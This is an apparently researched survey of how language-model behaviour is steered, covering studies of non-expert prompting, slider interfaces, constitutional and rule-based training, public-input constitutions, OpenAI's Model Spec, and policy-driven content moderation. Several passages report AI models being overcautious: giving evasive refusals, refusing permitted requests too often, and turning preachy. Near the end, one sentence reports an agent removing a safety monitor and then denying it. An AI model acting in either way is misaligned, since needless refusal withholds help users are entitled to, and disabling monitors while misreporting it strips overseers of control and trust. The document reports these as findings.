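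The search used labelled questions to choose among many candidate prompts, and the general techniques did not, so part of its advantage comes from that selection. The prompts also transferred poorly to other models and tasks. When Batorski and colleagues tried to make the 27-billion-weight model answer every mathematics problem with a prime number, a plain instruction worked 66% of the time and the best unrelated prompt worked 15% of the time. The three smaller models produced primes only 13% to 17% of the time with either kind of prompt, so the instruction apparently had little effect on them.

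This means a change in the volunteer's wording may improve the filter for reasons unrelated to what she wrote. If she swaps "keep" for "retain" and the filter catches three more insults, she may have learned nothing about how to state her rule.

### Watching people write prompts

The best-known study of non-experts writing prompts is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, by Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023). They built BotDesigner, a tool for making a chatbot without programming, and watched 10 people without expertise in AI use it to improve a chatbot that guides someone through a recipe. Users wrote instructions for the chatbot, talked to it, and changed the instructions when it did something wrong. The tool also let them collect the chatbot's mistakes and test a revised prompt on all of them, to see which it had fixed and whether it had caused new ones.

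None of the 10 used this feature for systematic testing. They changed the prompt when they noticed a problem and moved on once the next conversation went well. They also generalised too readily. One good reply could convince them that a prompt worked, and one bad reply could convince them that the model couldn't do what they wanted.

Many of the participants' difficulties came from habits that work well with people. A new employee who follows an instruction once will probably follow it again, so there is little reason to check it against many earlier cases, but a language model may follow it in one conversation and not in the next. Participants also tended to describe what they wanted, as they would to a colleague, and were reluctant to put examples in the prompt, although examples often helped.

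Ten people is a very small sample, and they used a model from the GPT-3 generation. Current models follow instructions far more reliably, so some of the participants' frustrations have probably gone away. Their failure to test is less likely to have changed, because it depends more on people than on models. The volunteer would make the same mistake if she added her sentence about quotations, saw the filter let the comment about the mayor through, and left it running without testing it further.

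In a later and larger study, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning programming students at three institutions who wrote prompts for a model that produces code. The students struggled to write and revise prompts, even for problems at their own level. They struggled even though the code from every attempt was automatically and immediately tested, a step that the users of BotDesigner had neglected.

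*Substance Beats Style* examined why such students fail. The information in a prompt predicted whether it would succeed, while poor technical vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students often got stuck making trivial edits. Someone who changes "remove rude comments" to "delete impolite comments" has the same difficulty, because both prompts omit the instruction to keep quotations. This is encouraging for non-experts, who often have the missing information, but they first have to realise that the model needs it. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) still describe vague and incomplete prompts as a common problem, and designed a 45-minute lesson to address it.

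### Sliders and guided questions

Another approach is to change the interface so that people don't have to put everything into words themselves. Three experiments from 2026 compared such interfaces with ordinary prompting. Their tasks involved writing style or web pages, whereas a 37-person comparison of labels, rules and prompts involved moderating content. Nearly all the participants in the three experiments were used to language models.

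Zhang and colleagues built Malleable Prompting, a system that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider that sets λ, "3 paragraphs" becomes a number to raise or lower, and "add a table" becomes a switch. The system also highlights the words in the output that each control made more or less likely. To explain why the system was needed, one participant described trying to halve a text with ordinary prompts and ending up with a fifth of its original length.

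The 12 participants used language models for writing every day and rated their own prompting skill at about 5 out of 7. The researchers showed them target texts and asked them to reproduce each one as closely as possible, using either the controls or ordinary prompts with the same model. Each target had four required features, such as a formal tone or a certain audience. Two raters who didn't know which method had produced each result counted how many of these features it had.

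| | Ordinary prompts | Malleable Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Required features achieved (out of 4) | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Participants' sense of control (out of 7) | 4.08 | 6.25 |
| Transparency, as participants rated it (out of 7) | 3.08 | 6.17 |

The results improved from about 83% of the required features to 90%, but the participants' experience improved much more. They may have rated transparency too generously. When the researchers moved a slider, the probability of a highlighted word changed in the direction the highlight suggested 81% of the time, compared with 67% for words without a highlight. The highlights were informative, but a user could easily mistake them for a full explanation.

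A separate test without participants better shows how precise the sliders are. The researchers compared them with typing a level into the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", and had another model rate the results on the same seven-point scale. Raising the typed level by one point raised the rating by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.61 for the slider. Ideally, both figures would be 1. The rating model agreed only moderately with people, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

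In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues addressed the missing information more directly. Their system asks for a short description of a web page, then asks multiple-choice questions about when and where people will use the page, its tone, the main actions, what should stand out and what to avoid. It turns the answers into a prompt for a model that writes the code. Twelve people from a university, most of them with programming experience, built one page this way and another by typing prompts freely.

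With the questions, participants typed about 24 fewer words when revising their pages, but they took almost 16 minutes longer. They found the two methods about equally demanding, and their ratings of how well the page reflected their intentions were almost identical. Nobody else judged the pages, so the study can't show whether the questions improved them. Eight of the 12 still preferred the questions, and ten said the questions had encouraged them to think harder about what they wanted. Several found the questions slow or repetitive.

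Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, tried to help people who don't know what to ask for. Their system has a model write 30 versions of a text, finds the main differences in its internal activity between versions, and offers up to three of these differences as sliders, named by another model. Sixteen experienced users revised texts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. They took 3.2 minutes per text with the sliders, compared with 5.7 with prompts, and reported much less effort and frustration. Their median rating of their own success was 6 out of 7 with both methods, but again no one else assessed the texts.

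All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to request those changes in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but did not know how to phrase the request, and found what they needed in a slider labelled "Dissonance". The labels were only approximate, and participants disagreed about whether a slider changed only what its label described. To check what a slider had done, 13 used a view that marked the changed words.

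## Written principles used to train models, from 2022

A prompt or a slider steers a model only while someone is using it. A model's default behaviour, including what it refuses to do, depends on its weights. Developers first shaped this behaviour mainly with people's judgements of the model's responses, and since 2022 they have also trained models on written principles. Anyone can read these principles, and members of the public have written some. But only the developer can train a model on them, and it is hard to tell how closely the trained model follows them.

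### What raters leave unsaid

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a model on people's preferences. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second network, the preference model, to predict their choices by giving each response a score. The language model then generates responses, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

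The raters' choices don't record their reasons. As Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI*, RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of these labels, and nobody can work out their combined effect. Raters for an earlier assistant from their company, Anthropic, had tended to reward evasive replies, such as "I can't answer that", to harmful requests. Although nobody had written a rule telling it to, the assistant learned to avoid controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

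### Answer, critique and revise

Bai and colleagues replaced the raters' judgements about harm with a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it would comply with harmful requests. The first stage has five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. For example, when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
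2. The program asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The program asks for a new version without the harmful content. The model now advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk.
4. The program repeats the critique and revision, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time, until it has four revisions.
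5. The researchers train a fresh model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers.

The final training examples leave out the critiques and principles, so the new model learns to give the revised kind of answer straight away. The researchers used about 183,000 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers also included ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

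The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised the answer without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but these results suggest that the critiques are a poor guide to what improved the answers.

The second stage works like RLHF, except that an AI compares the responses for harm. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the program rescales these to 0.75 and 0.25 and uses them as the label.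 The preference model learns from these labels and from human labels about helpfulness.

The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100% for nearly every choice, and the model trained on those labels gave extreme responses. They fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that a 97% preference counted as 60%.

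People who compared the finished models judged the constitutional one less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. The constitutional model almost never gave evasive answers, and usually explained its objections. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the company had asked the original raters simply for the more harmless response, whereas the people comparing the finished models had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasion. This change of aim probably accounts for some of the difference. But the constitutional method also made such changes easier, because the researchers could rewrite a principle without collecting thousands of new labels.

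Too much training made the model preachy. It scolded users or added stock phrases telling them that they were valued and cared for. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated responses and trained again. This seemed to help, although they judged it only by reading samples.

### Scoring a response by small propositions

A broad principle leaves the feedback model to decide what matters in a response. In *Rule-Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI instead divided a policy into small propositions that are true or false of a response, such as "it contains a brief apology" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus a score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness.

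The table uses invented numbers to apply this method to three possible replies to the request about the neighbour's wifi. The policy calls for a polite refusal.

| | Weight | Scolding refusal | Polite refusal | Hacking instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to help | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Apologises briefly | 1 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Judges the user | −2 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Explains how to hack | −5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
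| Rule-based score | | 1.01 | 3.83 | −4.79 |
| Helpfulness score | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Total | | 1.51 | 4.33 | −0.79 |

The hacking instructions would easily rank first on helpfulness alone, but the rules rank them last. The weights have to be large enough to override the helpfulness score, so Mu and colleagues used a program to fit the weights to example responses whose correct order followed from the policy.

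This makes the score unusually easy to read and correct. If the people who wrote the policy decide that apologies are unnecessary, they can set that weight to zero and immediately see that the polite refusal falls to 3.36 and still ranks first. The model itself changes only after more training.

Mu and colleagues used an F1 score that combined how often the model avoided unsafe answers with how often it answered requests it should not refuse. Training with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. The model trained on human feedback lost points because it refused too often, a problem Anthropic's earlier assistant also had.

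### Training a model to reason from a policy

Both of these methods train the model on revised answers or scores, so it learns the principles indirectly. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught a model the text of the policy itself. They put the relevant policy in the prompt and had a model reason about it before answering. Another model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the reasoning and answers they had kept, so that it had to recall the policy from its weights.

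The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the policy scored the model's answers. The grader did not see the model's reasoning at this stage, because rewarding it directly might have taught the model to write reasoning that only looked good. The researchers used the method on OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 better resisted attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

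People did not have to write the example reasoning, so their main contribution was the policy. Its wording therefore has a lot of influence, and it matters more who writes the policy.

### A constitution from the public

Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as ad hoc, and thought a wider group should develop such principles in future. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with members of the American public. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

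The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't allow them to select by race. They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers provided 21 statements to start with, because people in pilots without examples had often been confused about what to write. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

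The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive or impossible to achieve by training on principles, which left 275. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. They preferred to reword unclear statements rather than delete them, so they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

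Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements using a program that sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then estimated the probability that someone in each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If 95% and 60% agree, it scores only 0.57, even though 77.5% of all participants would agree if the groups were equal in size. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.

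*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring tempered this, because strong opposition from either group was enough to exclude a statement, but a minority spread across both groups had no such protection. Most statements were not very divisive, and the median score was 0.70.

Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

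About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides of an issue and accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of the public's principles described something the AI should do, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the random numbers used in training. They scored the models on general knowledge questions, school mathematics and people's preferences between responses. The preference scores use the Elo system, also used in chess, in which only differences between scores matter.

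| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A lead of 22 Elo points means people would prefer one model over the other about 53% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant, and its direction is slightly uncertain because the researchers describe the scores as harmlessness but label them "harmfulness" in their table.

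The models differed most clearly in social bias. In a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The public model's answers to political survey questions matched those of every political group less closely, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

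The public model was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained at length why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written these prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the responses don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

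The experiment shows that members of the public can supply usable principles, though experts still had to select, merge and reword them. It is much less clear whether the public got the behaviour it wanted. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and they trained only one model on each, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The participants had seen no examples of model behaviour, so people who agreed that an AI should be "unbiased" might have disagreed about almost any actual answer.

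*Chain of Alignment* (2024) instead has the public choose the goals and specialists write the rules for reaching them. This requires less of the public, but participants have to trust that the specialists' rules serve those goals.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge responses to prompts on sensitive subjects, rather than to write principles. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

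Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. They didn't have to read the Spec. Instead, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec, then compared the two sets of rankings, which agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

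The 80% doesn't measure agreement with the text alone. The Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which may have influenced how it applied the rules.

OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

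The company adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. Its reviewers considered risks that the participants had not been asked to weigh, including whether more permissive rules could allow large-scale political manipulation. Proposals to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed.

Ranking examples avoids the problem of people agreeing on a word like "unbiased" while meaning different things by it. But someone then has to work out the rule behind the rankings, and may get it wrong. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant.

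### Specific rules and general principles

Both companies now rely heavily on explanation and judgement. Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, and lists several Claude models among its authors. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the document is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the standing instructions Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

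Willison also describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025, before Anthropic released the constitution. The document wasn't in the model's prompt, and Askell confirmed that the company had used it in training. The model had evidently learned much of the wording, though this doesn't show that it acts on the principles.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consisted mostly of direct instructions, including an order of priority for conflicting instructions. In October 2026, the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's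 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in practice. He thinks it still mainly sets rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. He also objects that OpenAI cut passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, treating them as matters of style.

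The argument for general principles is that nobody can foresee every situation, but a model that understands the purpose of a rule may be able to handle cases the rule's author didn't think of. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Anthropic says that models need to know why the company wants certain behaviour so that they can apply broad principles to new situations.

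The case for specific rules is that they leave less to interpretation. It is much easier to check whether a response contains an apology than whether it shows care. The Model Spec has included the statement that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI acknowledged in its public-input study that readers could interpret this statement in many ways and so rank the same responses differently.

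A model that uses judgement may also override what someone asked for because it has decided what they "really" want. The new Spec addresses this risk with the example of a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs. Mowshowitz complains that many of the other new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with difficult cases.

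Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared specific and general principles in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. Their simplest constitution had one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), a few general principles of this kind were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, but specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that using more principles did not make revised answers noticeably more harmless, though they thought it made the answers more varied.

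These experiments suggest using general principles for broad character and specific rules where details matter. They used models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models can probably do more with a general principle. Anthropic and OpenAI still keep some fixed rules. Azar notes that Anthropic's constitution absolutely forbids helping anyone make biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. A firm rule makes most sense where one mistake could be disastrous and its writers can describe the forbidden act in advance.

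### Readable text, delayed effects

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a constitution lets the public see and debate a model's values more easily than raters' choices do. This was clearly true of 16 short principles, but it is less true of a document as long as Anthropic's current one. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises the company for assuming that people wouldn't be interested in the details. He argues that if Anthropic thought the document was too difficult for the public, it should have produced a more accessible version.

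A constitution is readable, but the people who write it also lack the quick control that the volunteer has over her prompt. They have to produce new training data, train the model and test it before they know what a changed sentence does. A developer who needs faster corrections can put the policy in the prompt instead, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

Some of the text's meaning can also be lost in training. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model may misread a principle, the preference model may learn the feedback model's judgements imperfectly, and the language model may learn to give responses that score well without serving the principle's purpose. The stock phrases about users being valued were probably an example of the last problem.

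As Constantin reports, OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and that it is trying new training methods. A week earlier, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

To find such gaps, developers have to test each part of the document separately. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes giving its models prompts that each test one part of the Spec, and having another model grade the responses. The grader needs only the Spec in theory, but its grades were more accurate when researchers added a short note on what counted as following the Spec, such as that the response must be a single haiku and nothing else. Grading without the notes lets the researchers check where a model already interprets the Spec as they intended.

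## Rules, prompts and examples compared on content moderation, from 2024

Content moderation means deciding which posts a site should remove, hide or label. It suits a comparison of rules with examples because sites already have both written policies and records of past decisions. The people who know a policy best, such as volunteer moderators and policy specialists, rarely have training in machine learning. A filter can use labelled comments, lists of forbidden words or a policy in its prompt, so researchers can test all three methods on the same posts.

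The written policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's.

### Three ways to build a filter

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared the three methods in a study of 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities. Each participant imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments. They marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" by their own standards, and their filters were later tested against these verdicts. On average, they wanted to remove 35 of the 100. Their standards differed widely, and on half of the comments at most 75% of participants agreed on a verdict.

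Each participant then built a filter with each method, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- With labels, the participant marked further comments and the program trained a simple statistical classifier on them. It chose the comments it was least sure about, because those labels should teach it most.
- With keyword rules, the participant listed words that a comment had to contain, or must not contain, for the filter to remove it. The program suggested similar words and caught variant spellings.
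- With prompts, the participant described a kind of comment to remove and could add examples. A version of GPT-4 applied each description separately, so the program could show which one had led to a removal.

The table gives the average differences between the finished filters, in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with keyword rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |
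| Prompts compared with labels | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Keyword rules compared with labels | −0.4 | +9.7 | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Prompts had statistically significant advantages in recall and F1, and keyword rules had significantly higher precision than labels. No difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

Prompts caught many more unwanted comments but were no more accurate, because they also removed more harmless ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 35 should be removed. A keyword filter catches 14 of them and wrongly removes 9 others, while a prompt catches 22 and wrongly removes 17. Each filter makes 30 mistakes, so both are 70% accurate, but recall is 40% for the keywords and 63% for the prompt. The study's averages imply a similar tradeoff, with prompts catching about eight more unwanted comments per 100 comments and wrongly removing about eight more harmless ones.

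Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. One participant wanted to avoid an echo chamber and would rather see some infuriating comments than lose reasonable ones. Another didn't mind losing harmless posts because there were always plenty more to read.

Prompts also improved quickly. Wang and colleagues saved each filter every 30 seconds, and on average prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes. After that they improved very little, while the keyword filters continued to catch more. The prompts' lead over keywords in F1 shrank from 15.5 points after five minutes to 10.5 after 15, and the study was too short to show whether the lead would eventually have disappeared.

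Precision levelled off or fell slightly with both prompts and keywords. Participants tended to add new kinds of comment to remove because making an existing description more exact took more thought. As in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a lack of testing tools doesn't explain this, since participants could see how their filter classified other comments as they worked.

The results for labels depend partly on the simple classifier trained on them, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. Wang and colleagues also left out combined methods such as Snorkel, which trains a classifier on the outputs of rules. The GPT-4 model dated from late 2023, and current models would probably do better. All the comments were in English and about one political subject.

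### Why people mixed the methods

Prompts scored best, but when participants ranked the methods for use in real life, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the rankings of any two. Each method was easiest for a different kind of preference.

Labelling suited people who could recognize an unwanted comment but had not worked out why they didn't want it. They found it less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. But it frustrated people who already had a clear rule. One wanted to remove calls for violence and couldn't find any to label. Another worried that if all the comments marked for removal happened to mention Texas, the classifier would learn to remove comments about Texas.

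Prompts suited clear, general preferences, such as a dislike of hate speech. One participant said that a keyword rule against 1,000 words has to list them all, but a language model can work out the rest from ten. Some ideas also don't fit into word lists. Someone who wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations made one list of attacks and another of organisations, but the rule matched any comment with a word from each list, whether or not the attack was on the organisation.

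Keyword rules suited narrow subjects. To avoid all news of a particular bombing, for example, a participant would write a short list of words, because a prompt might also remove comments about similar events. Participants also understood the mistakes of keyword filters best, but this didn't always help them correct those mistakes, since the same word can be offensive in one comment and harmless in another.

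Many people borrowed from the other methods when their prompts stopped improving. Some wrote keyword rules as prompts, such as an instruction to remove texts that call people "stupid", "dumb" or "idiots", hoping the model would catch misspellings without generalising further. Others pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged, and four people used more than five such examples. One participant pasted in an unwanted comment, but the model still kept it.

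One person couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from comments that merely used words like "shoot" or "kill". The volunteer with the comment filter has a similar problem with quoted insults. Adding a few well-chosen quotations to her prompt might help the model distinguish them from direct insults.

The methods also differ in how much unpleasant material people have to read, which matters to someone building a filter to avoid abuse. Participants looked at an average of 133 comments when labelling and 127 when writing keyword rules, but 53 when writing prompts.

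### Models that read the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models designed to apply whatever written policy a developer gives them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with conventional moderation classifiers, which are trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy. These classifiers learn what the flagged examples have in common but are not given the policy itself, so they must be retrained when it changes. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy with each post and reasons in writing about how the policy applies before giving a verdict.

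The model's training still involves human judgement. The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This taught the tool how to reach a verdict from a policy. A developer can then supply a policy that the model has never seen, such as a gaming forum's rules about discussing cheats.

OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for sites with too few examples to train a classifier. It also admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. So a written policy can replace a small or medium set of labels, but perhaps not a very large one. Few volunteers will ever have that many labels, though a large platform might.

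Reading a policy for every post is also slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out posts that might be harmful, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. This kind of reasoning still used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some of the company's launches.

Developers can read the model's reasoning, which may help them find a sentence in their policy that the model has misapplied. In its developer notes, OpenAI advises against showing this reasoning to the general public.

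Other developers have adopted the design. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that accepts a freely written policy and can either reason first or answer at once. Reasoning raised F1 from 72% to 83% under a policy for a game, but lowered it from 86% to 73% under a policy for a film.

A model given a policy may still fall back on what it learned in training. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested this on more than 20 general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote four sets of rules for different settings and allowed anything the rules did not forbid. For example, the rules for reviews on a shopping site forbade all insults, while those for live chat about esports forbade only some, such as insults based on gender. A comment calling another player useless would therefore break the first set of rules but not the second.

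The models often failed to change their verdicts when the rules changed, particularly when a rule permitted something they had learned to treat as harmful. Most of the verdicts that Dong and colleagues counted as correct came from three language models, and people decided the cases where all three disagreed. Some apparent failures may therefore be errors in those verdicts.

### Policy text or past decisions

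A site that wants a model to follow its policy can give it the text, or it can show the model how moderators have decided earlier cases. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. The posts came in four groups of 1,000:

- Random posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules.
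- Posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled. The researchers judged 83.7% of these harmful, so the service had probably been too strict with some of the others.
- Posts that closely resembled labelled ones but had no label themselves. The researchers judged 34.6% of these harmful.
- Posts from verified organisations, none of which broke the rules.

The researchers divided the policy into three parts. The first briefly defines each label, such as "rude" or "threat". The second sets out the reasons and general principles behind the policy. The third explains in detail what each label covers and its exceptions. For instance, crude language is allowed if it doesn't attack a person or group. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so the researchers assembled this part from other documents, partly using a language model. The test therefore shows what detailed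 rules can do, but not how well Bluesky's own would work.

The details helped most. With only the short definitions, models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the details roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the reasons behind the policy helped some models, but less consistently. It seems that models can already roughly recognize rudeness, and mostly need a description of what a particular site prohibits.

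To test the other approach, Majumdar and colleagues kept the short definitions but replaced the reasons and details with past decisions. They gave the models ten labelled posts for each kind of harm and ten safe ones. The table compares results on the random posts for the full policy and for the best way of choosing these examples.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, policy text | 55% | 67% | 60% |
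| Gemini 3.5, past decisions | 53% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemma 4, policy text | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 4, past decisions | 31% | 92% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6, policy text | 31% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6, past decisions | 27% | 88% | 42% |
| Bluesky's moderation service | 100% | 12% | 22% |

For Gemini 3.5, the best model, the two approaches were practically equal. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 caught many more harmful posts with past decisions, but also raised more false alarms. This group had fewer than 30 harmful posts, so one post changes recall by about four percentage points, and small differences in the table are meaningless. The models' advantage over Bluesky's service is much too large to be due to chance. But even Gemini 3.5 was wrong in almost half of its flags, so a site that automatically removed the posts it flagged would remove many harmless ones.

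The choice of examples had a large effect. Typical examples, meaning the posts closest to the average for their label, worked best, and those most similar to the post under review worked worst. On average, the ten models flagged 13.6% of harmless posts when given typical examples and 28.7% when given similar ones. Most of the models' errors were harmless posts labelled as rude. This may be partly because the safe examples came from organisations such as news outlets and universities, so a heated but permitted reply would resemble the rude examples more than the safe ones.

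Using past decisions as examples also costs much more, because the model has to process all the example posts and their images along with each new post. For the full set of 4,000 posts, the cost rose from about $41 to $113 with Gemini 3.5 (2.7 times as much) and from $63 to $2,001 with GPT-5.6 (32 times as much). Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own computers, took more than six times as long.

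Models made for safety checks did worse than general ones. Llama Guard, trained on its developers' fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 14% on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised this to 24%, but Llama 4, the general model it was built from, reached 44% with the same policy. Shieldstral, a small model that is supposed to accept any policy, scored 13% because it flagged about a third of all posts. The comparison did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

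### Rules that models never cite

For the posts that Bluesky had labelled, Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to justify their verdicts by quoting the parts of the policy they had relied on. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and three other models each left between 46.9% and 47.5% uncited.

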